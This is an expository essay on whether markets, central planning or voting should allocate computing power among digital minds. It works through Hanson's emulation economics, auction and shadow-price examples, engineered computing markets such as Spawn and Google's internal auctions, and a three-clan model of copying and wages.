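# Voting or markets: who should allocate computing power among digital minds

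## Digital minds and what computing power means to them

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Some may be emulations, which copy the structure of a particular human brain into software. Others may be AI systems that resemble no individual person. Either kind may have interests of its own, and both need computing power, meaning processing, memory and the energy to run them. Whoever allocates computing power decides which minds run, how fast they think and how many copies exist.

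Human societies distribute scarce things mainly by buying and selling, or by deciding together, usually by vote, who gets what. Both methods developed among beings who reproduce slowly and cannot duplicate themselves. Researchers have been writing for about thirty years about how well either method would work among beings able to make copies of themselves.

### Where the question came from

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described the scenario that much of the debate builds on. Hanson supposed that researchers learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses, before they understand its larger organisation. They take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the complete model on a computer. If the model of each part is good enough, the whole behaves as the original person would. He called the result an upload and compared the process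 to moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. He thought the largest consequences would come from copying uploads. He remarked that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, but most of the article concerns markets, in which lenders finance new copies and the copies compete for work.

Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, expanded his ideas into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). It calls uploads "ems" and all the ems copied from one human a "clan". The book mostly assumes competitive markets and light regulation. It discusses voting only briefly, and Hanson judges that one vote per em would work badly but that votes weighted by speed might be feasible.

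*Ideas wanted*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, opened with a post written on behalf of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The post listed features that people claim for democratic government, such as legitimacy and equality, and invited readers to say which could exist in a world of ems. Readers' suggestions ranged from requiring a mind to share its vote with its copies to banning copying outright.

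Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom added the problem of distribution in two papers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argued that some digital minds could draw far more well-being from a given resource than humans can. It also noted that if digital minds multiplied until they were the majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over transfer payments and the property system. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argued that once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds.

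### Minds, copies and speed

Definitions of a digital mind differ on whether it must be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025) required a capacity for subjective experience in *Futures with Digital Minds*, their survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. The median answers gave a 90 per cent probability that such minds are possible in principle, 20 per cent that someone will have created one by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find the subject important. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, looked instead for observable traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and regards digital minds as still largely hypothetical. Rules for sharing hardware can be written before the question of consciousness is settled, because a system with stable goals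 could press a claim or keep a contract even if nobody knew whether it felt anything.

To copy a digital mind, someone reads out its state and writes it into blank hardware. The copy starts with the same memories and skills as the original, and then the two diverge. A clan is the set of all copies that descend from one original mind, whether that was a human brain or an AI system. Counting a clan's members can be hard. Shiller points out that a single model on a single cluster of processors might provide the conversation of a hundred virtual friends, which an observer could call one mind or a hundred. Anyone who wants to give each mind a vote or a ration has to decide how to count them.

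One unit of computing power is the amount a mind needs to keep running at human speed. Hanson assumed in 1994 that an upload at this speed would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. In his later book, he estimates that uploads would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware.

Digital minds can run faster on more hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em, or brain emulation, is proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. A thousand times the hardware needed to run a mind at human speed would therefore run it a thousand times faster. Shulman and Bostrom also expect speed to rise almost in proportion to spending at low speeds, but they expect each further increase to cost more as the hardware approaches its technical limits.

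The computing power a digital mind needs to run at human speed is loosely comparable to subsistence for a human. A human below subsistence starves, but a digital mind with too little computing power can slow down. With a thousandth of the human-speed amount, it would experience a little under nine hours in a calendar year. Hanson expects ems (brain emulations) to retire at low speeds because slow retirement is so cheap. The danger is that slow retirees would experience the faster world's wars and collapses in quick succession.

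### What computing power does for a digital mind

Humans need food, shelter, medicine and time, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. Karnofsky (2021) observes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that digital people could be free of every material need except computing resources. Computing power would then have to serve purposes that several different goods serve for humans.

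Computing power serves a digital mind first as a body, because the mind cannot run without hardware. Hanson wrote of copies who run out of money and face eviction from their own brains. *Against Coercion* (2026) contains a proposal that an AI system should own its weights (the learned numbers that make it the system it is) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that this ownership should be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. The comparison is persuasive for the hardware a mind needs to run at all, but much less so for additional hardware that lets it run faster or make copies. Even for the minimum, the comparison is imperfect, because a digital mind can move to another machine of the same capacity, while a human needs one particular body.

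Computing power also affects how long a digital mind lives, though losing its hardware need not kill it if somebody has saved its state. Hanson thinks ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running an emulation can count as survival for the human it copies, much as waking from a coma does. A digital mind can therefore be running, stored or erased, and a stored mind depends on someone later giving it hardware to run on. Storage is cheap, but someone must still provide the memory. Owners may have a commercial incentive to erase minds instead. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner who deletes a mind can immediately replace it with the newest edition and earn more from the same machine, so minds capable of very long lives could have very short life expectancies.

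More computing power can also make a digital mind run faster. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if a mind experiences a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, its gain from living longer should be measured in subjective years. On that view, a wealthy digital mind can buy more life directly, which wealthy humans can do only within narrow limits. Speed also brings influence. Hanson expects managers to run fast, and he thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems partly because leaders could run faster than their subjects.

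Lastly, digital minds need blank hardware to reproduce. In Hanson's account, an upload population could grow as fast as factories made new brains and bodies, provided someone paid for them. Most of his economic argument follows from this, including the prediction that wages would fall.

A digital mind can use a unit of computing power to run faster or to run a copy of itself, but not both at once. If a mind owns 400 units, it can run alone at 400 times human speed or share the hardware with 399 copies, with all 400 running at human speed. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation and that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, both arrangements produce 400 subjective years in each calendar year. An allocator who cared only about the total would be indifferent between them, even though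 one person lives all 400 years in the first case and 400 people live one year each in the second. Theories of fair division usually address how to divide something among a given set of people, but here the division also determines who those people are.

All this matters less if hardware is plentiful. Shiller projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and still concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number in those decades. Consumer interest and social acceptance would probably limit it first. As he says, this conclusion assumes that people will build digital minds to serve existing human needs, which a finite number of minds can satisfy. That is reasonable for companion software in the 2030s, but it fails for minds that own hardware and make copies for their own reasons, because demand then has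 no cap comparable to the number of human customers. His projections from chip supply also set aside only 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of computing power for digital minds, and somebody has to decide how large that share should be.

### Ownership, use and creation

Arguments about who should allocate computing power often run together three decisions that a society could make in different ways.

A mind's or a clan's endowment is what it owns before any trade or vote. Under present law, digital minds would own nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights, and makes a case for letting them hold property, enter contracts and sue for harm. Without such rights, humans and their companies would own all the hardware, and a digital mind could run on it only with their permission.

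Even when each machine has an owner, somebody must still decide what it runs in the next hour. That could be the owner, a tenant who has paid for the hour, a public office or an assembly.

The remaining decision is who may create a new mind and what that mind may claim. Even a market in which everyone respects property needs a rule for this. Hanson describes lenders who advance a copy the price of its own brain and body, so the copy starts life in debt and works to pay it off. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a society might require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs, or might limit reproduction by issuing a quota of permits.

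Much of the alarm in this literature comes from imagining that the same party makes all three decisions. Karnofsky warns against letting whoever owns a server run whatever they want on it, including copies of anyone, because owners could then create people to experiment on or force to work. The harm comes from what this rule lets owners create and do, and a law could forbid those things while leaving the servers privately owned. Bostrom and Shulman want something close to this, with public oversight of any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. Similarly, the worry about digital majorities is that a clan could gain control of everyone's property if it may copy itself freely and every copy may vote. A limit on copying would address this worry, as would a different voting rule or a constitutional protection for property. These remedies have very different drawbacks,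 which are easy to overlook if one treats the issue as a contest between democracy and capitalism.

### Markets, votes and central allocation

Under market allocation, computing power goes to whoever pays the price at which demand equals supply. Under central allocation, one body, elected or unelected, assigns computing power directly, and it may use prices or ignore them. Under collective political control, the members of a society decide together, usually by vote, who gets computing power or by what rules others will assign it. Majority rule is a form of collective control in which the option that more than half of the votes support binds everyone. This definition doesn't specify how many votes each mind has.

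These terms overlap. Central allocation doesn't require a vote, since a dictator can impose it, and voters can choose a market. They might keep all hardware in public ownership, auction its use by the hour and divide the proceeds, or they might protect private holdings and let the owners trade. Hanson suggests that em cities could replace central zoning and the central allocation of utilities with combinatorial auctions, in which bidders name prices for whole combinations of goods. An elected council could run such an auction. The opening post of *Ideas wanted* lists a tendency to produce market economies among the features that people claim for democracy. Commenters there doubted that democracy causes markets, and one offered China as a counterexample, but the two can coexist either way.

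A market cannot supply all of its own rules. Before anyone can sell an hour of processing, some authority has to decide who owns it, whether a digital mind can sign a contract, and whether a copy inherits its original's debts. Voting and trading therefore compete directly only over the use of hardware. The disagreement over ownership and creation is about how far a majority may go in changing the rules for trading.

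### An economy of three clans

These points are easier to test in a small invented economy with 1,200 units of hardware, where each mind needs 1 unit to run. Three clans own all the hardware, and the minds within each clan hold equal shares.

| Clan | Minds | Units owned | Units per mind | Share of all minds | Share of all hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 800 | 400 | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| B | 10 | 300 | 30 | 8.9% | 25.0% |
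| C | 100 | 100 | 1 | 89.3% | 8.3% |
| Total | 112 | 1,200 | 10.7 (mean) | 100% | 100% |

The example assumes that the stock of hardware stays fixed, that speed is proportional to hardware, and that storing or copying a mind requires nothing beyond the hardware on which the copy runs. Real systems would break each of these assumptions to some degree. The example also takes the endowments as given. Clan A may have bought its 800 units with earnings or received them from a government, and some arguments about whether it should keep them depend on which.

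Running all 112 minds at human speed takes 112 units and leaves 1,088 spare, so no mind in this economy has to stop for lack of hardware. Computing power is scarce because minds want to do more than just run. If each mind uses all its units for speed, a member of clan A lives 400 subjective years in a calendar year, a member of clan B lives 30, and a member of clan C lives one. Clan C has no spare units, so to add a 101st member it must buy or borrow a unit, or slow all its members down by about one per cent.

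The mean holding among the 112 minds is 10.7 units. The median is only 1 unit, because the minds in the middle of the wealth ranking belong to clan C. An equal division would therefore raise the holdings of 100 minds more than tenfold at the expense of the other 12.

Copying changes these figures without any trade or vote. Clan A can give up its speed and use its 800 units to run 800 minds at the human rate. The economy then has 910 minds, 88 per cent of them in clan A, and the mean holding falls to 1.3 units, although each clan still owns the hardware it started with.

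## How prices would divide computing power, and whether a planner could do as well

The minds in the three-clan economy could easily want more spare hardware than there is. The owners could auction it, raising the price until the minds want only as much as is for sale. Computer engineers have run auctions for processing time since the 1960s. A planner could instead decide who gets what, and economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a planner can do as well as a market.

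### An auction for ten units

Suppose an owner offers ten units of hardware for one hour and three digital minds bid for them. X wants six units at up to 5 each, Y wants five at up to 3 each, and Z wants four at up to 2 each. The auctioneer announces a low price, asks each bidder how many units it wants, and keeps raising the price while the answers add up to more than ten.

At a price of 1, the bidders want 15 units, but only 10 are available. Above 2, Z drops out and demand falls to 11, which is still one too many. At 3, Y neither gains nor loses by buying, so it will accept anything from zero to five units. The auctioneer gives X its six units and Y the other four. No other price would work, because below 3 the bidders want at least 11 units, and above 3 only X is still buying and it wants at most six.

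| Bidder | Units wanted | Value per unit | Units received | Value received | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 10 | 42 | 30 | 12 |

The ten units are worth 42 to the minds that receive them, and no other division is worth more. Moving a unit from X to Y would reduce the total by 2, and moving one from Y to Z would reduce it by 1. "Worth" here means willingness to pay, so a rich mind with a trivial use for hardware can outbid a poor mind that needs it urgently.

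### The same price without a market

A planner who knew all these values could reach the same division without an auction. The planner would choose the numbers of units x, y and z for the three minds so as to

maximise 5x + 3y + 2z

subject to x + y + z ≤ 10, x ≤ 6, y ≤ 5 and z ≤ 4.

The best plan gives units to the highest-value uses first, so x = 6, y = 4 and z = 0, and the total is 42. If the planner had an eleventh unit, Y would get it and the total would rise to 45. With nine units, the total would fall to 39. Economists call the value that one more unit would add under the best plan its shadow price. Here it is 3, the same as the auction price, although nobody has bought or sold anything.

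The two numbers agree for a mathematical reason. Every linear problem of this kind has a companion problem, known as its dual, in which the unknowns are prices instead of quantities. Let p be the price of a unit of hardware, and let a, b and c be the gain per unit that X, Y and Z make at that price. The dual problem is to

minimise 10p + 6a + 5b + 4c

subject to p + a ≥ 5, p + b ≥ 3 and p + c ≥ 2, with no number below zero.

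The solution is p = 3, a = 2 and b = c = 0, which gives 30 in auction revenue for the owner plus a gain of 12 for X, or 42 in total. Ygge and Akkermans (2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, cite a more general theorem. When the total is a sum of separate individual values and the participants share nothing except a limited supply, any market equilibrium is also the best plan.

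### When the planner has the wrong values

Now suppose that a unit has become worth only 1 to Y, but the planner still believes it is worth 3. The planner again assigns six units to X and four to Y. Y's four units now produce a value of 4, for a total of 34. Z would have got 8 from the same units, for a total of 38, so the planner's error loses 4. In an auction, Y would drop out as soon as the price passed 1. X and Z would then want exactly ten units between them, and the sale would end with six units going to X and four to Z.

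The planner could ask Y what a unit is worth. But if the hardware is free, Y has a reason to exaggerate. By claiming that each unit is worth 3, it would get four units, which it still has some small use for. In the auction, the same claim would cost Y 12 for units worth 4 in total.

In *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (2005), Lai simulated what happens when users can exaggerate the importance of their tasks. Ten users shared one processor. Each had a stream of tasks of varying size, value and deadline, and a task that finished late was worth nothing. Under one rule, users put weights on their own tasks and received processor time in proportion. When they set the weights honestly, the total value produced stayed high as the load grew. When every user put the maximum weight on every task, the value fell to zero once the processor was saturated, because it worked on tasks that missed their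 deadlines. Lai then gave each user an income of one credit a second to spend on processor time or save. Users who budgeted their credits selfishly produced about as much value as the honest ones had. Lai calls these results preliminary, and the selfish users all followed a single budgeting formula that he had written, so the simulation could not show whether cleverer users could exploit the market.

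In a small auction, bidders can often gain by asking for less than they want. If X asks for only five units in the first example, X and Y together want ten as soon as Z drops out, so the price stops at 2. X then gets five units at 2 each and gains 15, compared with 12 from honest bidding, but the total value falls from 42 to 40. An auction finds the best division when no bidder is large enough to move the price, which Ygge and Akkermans consider a reasonable assumption for a market of at least moderate size. It would be a poor assumption in the three-clan economy if the members of clan A, who own two thirds of the hardware, bought and sold as a group.

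A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction removes X's reason to understate its demand by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. X would pay 11 for its six units and Y would pay 8 for its four, and neither could do better by misstating its demand. But the auction no longer sets one price that everybody can see, the calculation becomes very hard when bidders want bundles of different goods, and a mind may gain by bidding under several identities.

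### Computing markets that engineers have built

The earliest of these markets allocated time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one user at a time. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction in which users bid for blocks of time with money they received according to the importance of their projects. The price moved with demand, and users gradually learned how to bid. The auction also avoided the regular swings in use that often came with monthly schemes. It set only who used the machine at which hour, since whoever handed out the money still decided whose work mattered most.

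Twenty years later, Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed using prices inside software as well. They called such systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Every processor and block of memory would have an owner who charged programs for using it, and programs would pass their costs on to whoever they served. A program could then make sensible choices with only local information, without knowing why memory had become more expensive. It should store a result, for example, if storage costs less than recomputing it for each request. If each recomputation costs 1 and three requests arrive every hour, storage is worth buying at 2 an hour but not at 4.

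Drexler and Miller also worked out starting rules for such a market in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988). Programs obtain processor time by auction and negotiate for storage. They pay rent to stay in memory, and the system evicts a program when nobody will cover its rent. Drexler and Miller saw no moral objection to this because simple programs have no freedom or dignity to protect, but that reasoning does not apply to software that has interests. They also criticized the schedulers in many operating systems, which give every running process an equal turn and so let a program enlarge its share of the machine by starting more processes. A society that gave each digital mind an equal turn would reward copying in the same way.

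Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) used Spawn, an early working system, to sell time on idle workstations at a Xerox research centre. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds, to programs that submitted sealed bids. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a program's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so each program does best by bidding what the slice is worth to it. If only one program wanted a machine, it paid nothing.

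The market slowed programs by about 10 per cent on networks of one to nine machines, and doubling the time slices to 120 seconds cut the loss to 7.6 per cent. Processor time roughly followed income. In a simulation with 64 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. With 36 machines and incomes in the ratio 10:5:1, the match was looser, at 12.11:4.68:1.

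Spawn's rule for dividing money is especially relevant to minds that can copy themselves. A program could split into many subtasks and spread over many machines, but the subtasks had to share the parent's income, so splitting brought no extra money. Spawn's budgets were neutral to copying, meaning that a clan would neither gain nor lose by splitting into more copies or merging them. Its auctions were less strict, because a program could declare its own subtasks "friendly", and the auctioneer then ignored their bids against one another when setting the price. This kept a program from wasting money by bidding against itself, but a clan with the same privilege could keep the price down by having its members stop competing.

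Prices in such a market can also swing widely. Waldspurger and colleagues examined a single repeated auction among three bidders with incomes of 1, 2 and 3 a round, who saved what they did not spend. The price averaged 6 but moved between 3 and 8. A digital mind whose income equalled the average price would sometimes be unable to pay for its hardware unless it had savings. When a Spawn program could not afford to continue, the system ended it and could not restart it. An operator could instead suspend a digital mind and store its state, but the mind would still lose the time it spent suspended. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested dropping the auction and dividing each machine continuously in proportion to income, which keeps the price steady. Lai preferred to let users buy a guaranteed share for a fixed period, though some reserved hardware might sit unused.

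*A Computational Economy for Grid Computing*, by Abramson, Buyya and Giddy, lists systems that traded computing power through posted prices, bargaining, tenders or barter. Only Spawn and one other system on the list used auctions. Their program, Nimrod-G, leased machines on a test network that spanned five continents. The user set a deadline and a budget, and could save money by accepting a later deadline. This option would be unusually useful to digital minds, since a mind that can run slowly can wait for cheap hardware without getting very bored.

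### Google's clock auctions

The most substantial trials took place inside Google, and Stokely, Winget and colleagues describe them in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025). Although the paper is dated 2025, the newest work it cites is from 2008, and the trials date from about then. Google had previously charged its engineering teams a fixed price for computing resources. In the trials, it gave teams budgets in internal dollars and let them buy from the company, sell to it and trade with one another.

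Teams bid for long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk in particular clusters. These resources are of little use separately, because a processor in one city cannot easily use memory in another. So a team could name a whole bundle, or several that would suit it equally well, and state the most it would pay. Software then ran the auction on the teams' behalf. At each step it found the cheapest acceptable bundle for every team, added up the demand for each resource, and raised the price of anything in short supply, until nothing was. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes.

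Google set each resource's opening price by multiplying its real cost by a factor that depended on how heavily teams were already using it. The factor was above 1 for crowded clusters and no higher than 1 for underused ones, and it rose steeply as a cluster approached full use. Teams therefore had a reason to move to less crowded clusters before bidding began.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Prices rose in oversubscribed clusters, and a number of groups moved to emptier ones. Most completed purchases were in underused clusters, and most completed sales were in crowded ones. Some teams paid a large premium to stay in a crowded cluster, even though cheaper hardware was available elsewhere, because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. A central planner would have had to guess each team's moving costs. Bidders also learned quickly. Over the last three auctions,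 the median gap between a winning bid and the final price shrank from 0.92 per cent to 0.25 and then 0.09 per cent. A few bids remained far off, however, and the share of trades that went through varied between 50 and 88 per cent.

Stokely and colleagues report a significant improvement in overall utilisation but give no figure. They compared the auctions with the earlier fixed prices, not with a well-informed planner. The trials show that a large organisation could run such a market and that its engineers responded to prices. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the bidding and how much from Google's choice of opening prices.

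Google's method can leave hardware unused because bidders received a whole bundle or nothing. Suppose that in the ten-unit example Y insisted on five units or none. The price would have to rise above 3 to drive Y out, and by then Z would have left too. X would take six units and four would go unused, for a total value of 30, although giving those four to Z would have produced 38. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure finds an outcome consistent with its prices but does not look for the best one, and that it can fail to settle when participants buy and sell at the same time. The waste should shrink when each bundle is small compared with the supply. Digital minds would also be easier to serve than Google's teams in one respect, because a mind that wants more speed can use almost any amount of extra hardware.

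### Why so few operators adopted markets

By 2005, Lai counted 17 years of enthusiastic papers on market-based allocation but could not find one such system available to the public, free or for sale. He attributed this to doubts among the engineers who would have to build them. They wondered whether markets were fair, whether users could predict their costs, and whether prices had any point without real money. He thought each doubt had an answer. For example, an operator can take credits from users who have saved too many, though this sacrifices some efficiency.

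He also blamed the division of labour between engineers and economists. Engineers often built systems that did not record usage in enough detail to charge for it, and economists designed auctions with little thought for speed. Lai gave the example of a web server that needs capacity during a sudden rush of visitors and cannot wait hours for an eBay sale to close. Delay would matter even more to a digital mind running at a thousand times human speed, which would experience a one-hour auction as lasting about six weeks.

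Miller and Drexler had given a different explanation in 1988. They thought programmers had not yet needed markets because better tools still let one person or a small team manage each system. In small systems, the overhead of accounting would also outweigh the benefit of better choices. They borrowed this point from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist, despite the efficiency of markets, because bargaining, advertising and checking on strangers all cost something. People who work together therefore often do better under direct instructions. Miller and Drexler expected computing to develop in the same way, with centrally directed groups that trade with one another.

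A clan of digital minds might become such a group. Copies that share memories and aims would need to bargain less than strangers, at least until their lives diverged. The three-clan economy might then contain three planned economies joined by a market. The slow adoption that Lai described does not show that markets for computing fail, because he wrote just before cloud companies made it ordinary to rent processors by the hour, mostly at posted prices.

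### The calculation debate when minds are software

The economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate about planning in 1920 by arguing that if the state owned all machines and raw materials, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices. Planners then could not tell which of two ways of making something cost less. The ten-unit example partly answers this argument by showing that hardware has a shadow price even if nobody sells it. But to calculate that price, the planner needs to know what each use is worth.

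Oskar Lange proposed a way round this in the 1930s. A planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods in surplus, while the managers of state enterprises treated those prices as given. Google's auctions were close to this scheme, since one company controlled the clusters, set the opening prices and raised them wherever teams asked for more than was available. The main difference was that the teams could also trade with each other and keep the proceeds in their budgets.

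Friedrich Hayek thought the real difficulty was that knowledge is scattered among many people. Miller and Drexler quote a 1937 passage in which he argued that a director could match the market's result only by having the combined knowledge of everybody in it. People in a workshop know when a machine is about to fail or an order has become less urgent, and much of this information is out of date before it reaches a ministry. Prices let people act on such facts without reporting them. When Y's value drops to 1, Y buys less, and Z can use the hardware without learning why it is cheaper.

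Hayek was writing about human beings, whose thoughts no planner could read. Whoever controls the hardware could in principle inspect a digital mind, because it is a file. How much inspection would help a planner depends on why the planner lacked the information.

If a planner lacks information because it is far from where computing power is used, inspection helps a great deal, since a planner with access to every machine need not wait for reports. Inspection may also help if minds lie about their needs. A mind can't usefully claim that computing power is worth 3 to it if the planner can look inside it and find that the value is 1. This would remove one of the main reasons for holding auctions. But minds could have no private thoughts about anything that affects their need for hardware, and the planner would need tools that can identify a preference from a huge set of numbers.

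Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, go further than inspection. They study large groups of learning programs whose designer chooses what each program will find rewarding. They argue that such a designer does not need auctions or other ways of getting honest answers, because the designer can shape the programs' whole psychology. This is a sensible engineering approach for programs without interests of their own. Applied to digital minds, it would mean that the planner satisfies everybody's preferences by deciding what they prefer. The planner could easily predict Y's demand if it had written that demand, but it could no longer claim that the plan served what Y wanted for itself.

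Inspection helps least when Y itself doesn't yet know what the hardware is worth. Most minds work out what they want when they face a choice, rather than consulting a stored list of values, so a planner may have to run the mind, or something very like it, to learn the result. In the three-clan economy, letting all 112 minds think at human speed for one minute of each hour uses only about 0.16 per cent of the hardware, while thinking for the whole hour would use 9.3 per cent. In an auction the minds do this thinking themselves, so the planner saves nothing by doing it for them. The planner would also be creating copies of people to question them, and would then have to decide what to do with the copies.

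More capable AI would make a planner better at prediction, but it would not settle the debate in the planner's favour, because the minds being planned for would become more capable too. They would take on more complicated projects and change their minds faster. A planner running on the same hardware as those minds has no obvious advantage over them. It is most likely to do well with stable, simple needs, such as the one unit of computing power that keeps a mind running at human speed, and least likely to do well with inventions and private projects whose value nobody has yet worked out.

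### A direct comparison: cooling a hundred offices

In simulations in the late 1990s, Ygge and Akkermans tested markets against central control on one engineering problem: dividing a limited supply of cold air among 100 offices in a building. Each office had a target temperature, and the sun reached different sides of the building at different times. They measured success by how evenly the shortfall in cooling fell across the offices.

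Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater had reported that a market in cold air did better than ordinary thermostats. Ygge and Akkermans reproduced that result, finding an improvement of at least a factor of ten, and then removed parts of the market to see why it worked. Performance stayed the same when they removed the influence of money, and also when they made bids independent of temperature. When they removed the auction, performance improved by about another factor of ten, partly because the measure ignored whether the building as a whole was too hot.

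The comparison was unfair because each office's bid used the average temperature of the whole building, which the independent thermostats did not have. When Ygge and Akkermans gave the same average to a conventional controller, it too did about ten times better than the original market.

Ygge and Akkermans then designed a market in which each office used only its own data. Each office told an auctioneer how much extra cold air it would want at each price, and the auctioneer found the price at which the requested changes added up to zero. Suppose two identical offices would like 3 and 1 extra units of cooling, and no extra is available. The price rises until each asks for 2 units less than it would like, so the first gets 1 more unit and the second gives up 1. A central controller that knew the average request, which is 2, would subtract it from each office's request and reach the same answer.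 Ygge and Akkermans proved that the two methods match in general, provided that no office is already at its minimum or maximum and none tries to manipulate the price. They summarized this as "local information plus market communication produces global control".

This is good evidence that a market can replace a central store of information, and equally good evidence that a planner who already has the information would do just as well without a market. It is weaker evidence about minds that could gain from deception, because the thermostats were only meant to reach temperatures set by engineers and did not understate demand to lower the price.

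### Who holds the auction

These results don't depend on who is in charge. Google's engineers did not elect its managers, and the managers used auctions. An elected assembly that assigned hardware by decree would lose the same 4 as any other planner if it misjudged Y's value. It could avoid the loss by holding an auction, as an elected government can when it sells broadcasting licences to the highest bidders.

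Suppose the ten units belong to the public and an elected council auctions them each hour. X still gets six, Y still gets four, and the council collects 30. It could share the money equally, give it to minds that cannot afford to run, or spend it on more hardware. If this choice doesn't change what the minds bid, the same minds get the hardware. But Z might bid more if it had more money, so how the council distributes the money would gradually affect who uses the machines. A council that wanted this could go further and give every mind an equal budget to trade with.

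The council cannot use the auction to choose among these policies. Waldspurger and colleagues discuss earlier simulations, by Donald Ferguson and others, in which programs bid for processors with arbitrary starting sums of money. Changing these sums hardly affected the system's overall performance, and the researchers did not examine what happened to the individual programs. Overall performance is a reasonable measure for an engineer who wants a busy network, but a digital mind has to care about its own share. Wolpert and Tumer point out that trading with money can improve a system's results by one measure and worsen them by another. Somebody must choose the measure before anyone can call the outcome efficient. The members of a society could vote on the measure and still let prices determine the hourly use of hardware.

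## Competition and subsistence when minds can be copied

The auction for ten units had three bidders regardless of the price, but minds that can copy themselves could add bidders whenever that was profitable. Most copies would have to earn the money for their hardware, so unrestricted copying would affect wages as well as the price of computing power. Hanson has argued since 1994 that in a competitive market wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a mind.

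### Why wages would fall

Hanson built his argument around an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more minds like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy must start from nothing. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even when the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware. She can reason in the same way about the next copy. The argument has five premises:

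1. Anyone with blank hardware can copy a trained mind quickly and cheaply.
2. Every trade has at least a few capable minds who will accept copying whenever a copy could earn its minimum.
3. Investors will pay for any copy that can earn more than it costs to run.
4. No law or agreement stops them.
5. Wages in a trade fall as more workers enter it.

Copying therefore continues until the wage falls to the lowest that any capable mind in the trade will accept. If most contract lawyers refused on principle to be copied, they would lose their work to copies of the one who agreed.

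Hanson adds that the minimum would fall. Minds willing to work for less would leave more copies, who would share their attitudes. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. Wages would stop falling when living on any less would make workers too unproductive to earn even that smaller amount. He doesn't expect minds to become as poor as possible, because those who invested in skills, or took enough leisure to work well, would earn more and eventually leave more copies.

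Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training a mind for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems (brain emulations) to compete for the work. If h is 1 a year, training costs 500 for each year of the skill's useful life, and e is zero, then ten copies would each have to earn 51 a year to cover their costs, but a thousand would each need only 1.5. In his book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds exist.

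He also expects wages to make up a larger share of the world's income than they do now. The owners of hardware and land could still take most of the gains, because workers would pay them nearly all of their wages as rent.

### Wages and rents among the three clans

The three clans have 112 minds and 1,200 units of hardware. Suppose each mind uses one unit to work for outside customers and any other units it has for its own pursuits. The wage is 12 credits a year with 112 workers, but it would be 3 with 700 workers and 2 with 1,200. Clans A and B together have 1,088 spare units, and each spare unit provides extra speed worth 1 credit a year to its owner.

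A member of clan C now agrees to unlimited copying. The first copy can rent a unit for slightly more than 1 credit and earn nearly 12. More copies follow as long as the wage exceeds the rent. By the time they fill the 1,088 spare units, the wage has dropped to 2 and competition for hardware has raised the rent to 2.

| Group | Minds | Income before copying | Wages after | Rent received or paid | Income after |
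|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clan A | 2 | 24 | 4 | +1,596 | 1,600 |
| Clan B | 10 | 120 | 20 | +580 | 600 |
| Clan C, original members | 100 | 1,200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Clan C, new copies | 1,088 | none | 2,176 | −2,176 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,344 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

Before copying, a clan's income depended on how many workers it had. Afterwards, each clan's original members receive 2 credits for every unit they own. Total income has risen, as Hanson predicts, but the copies have nothing left after paying rent. The 99 members of clan C who never agreed to copying have lost five sixths of their income, although they still own the hardware they run on.

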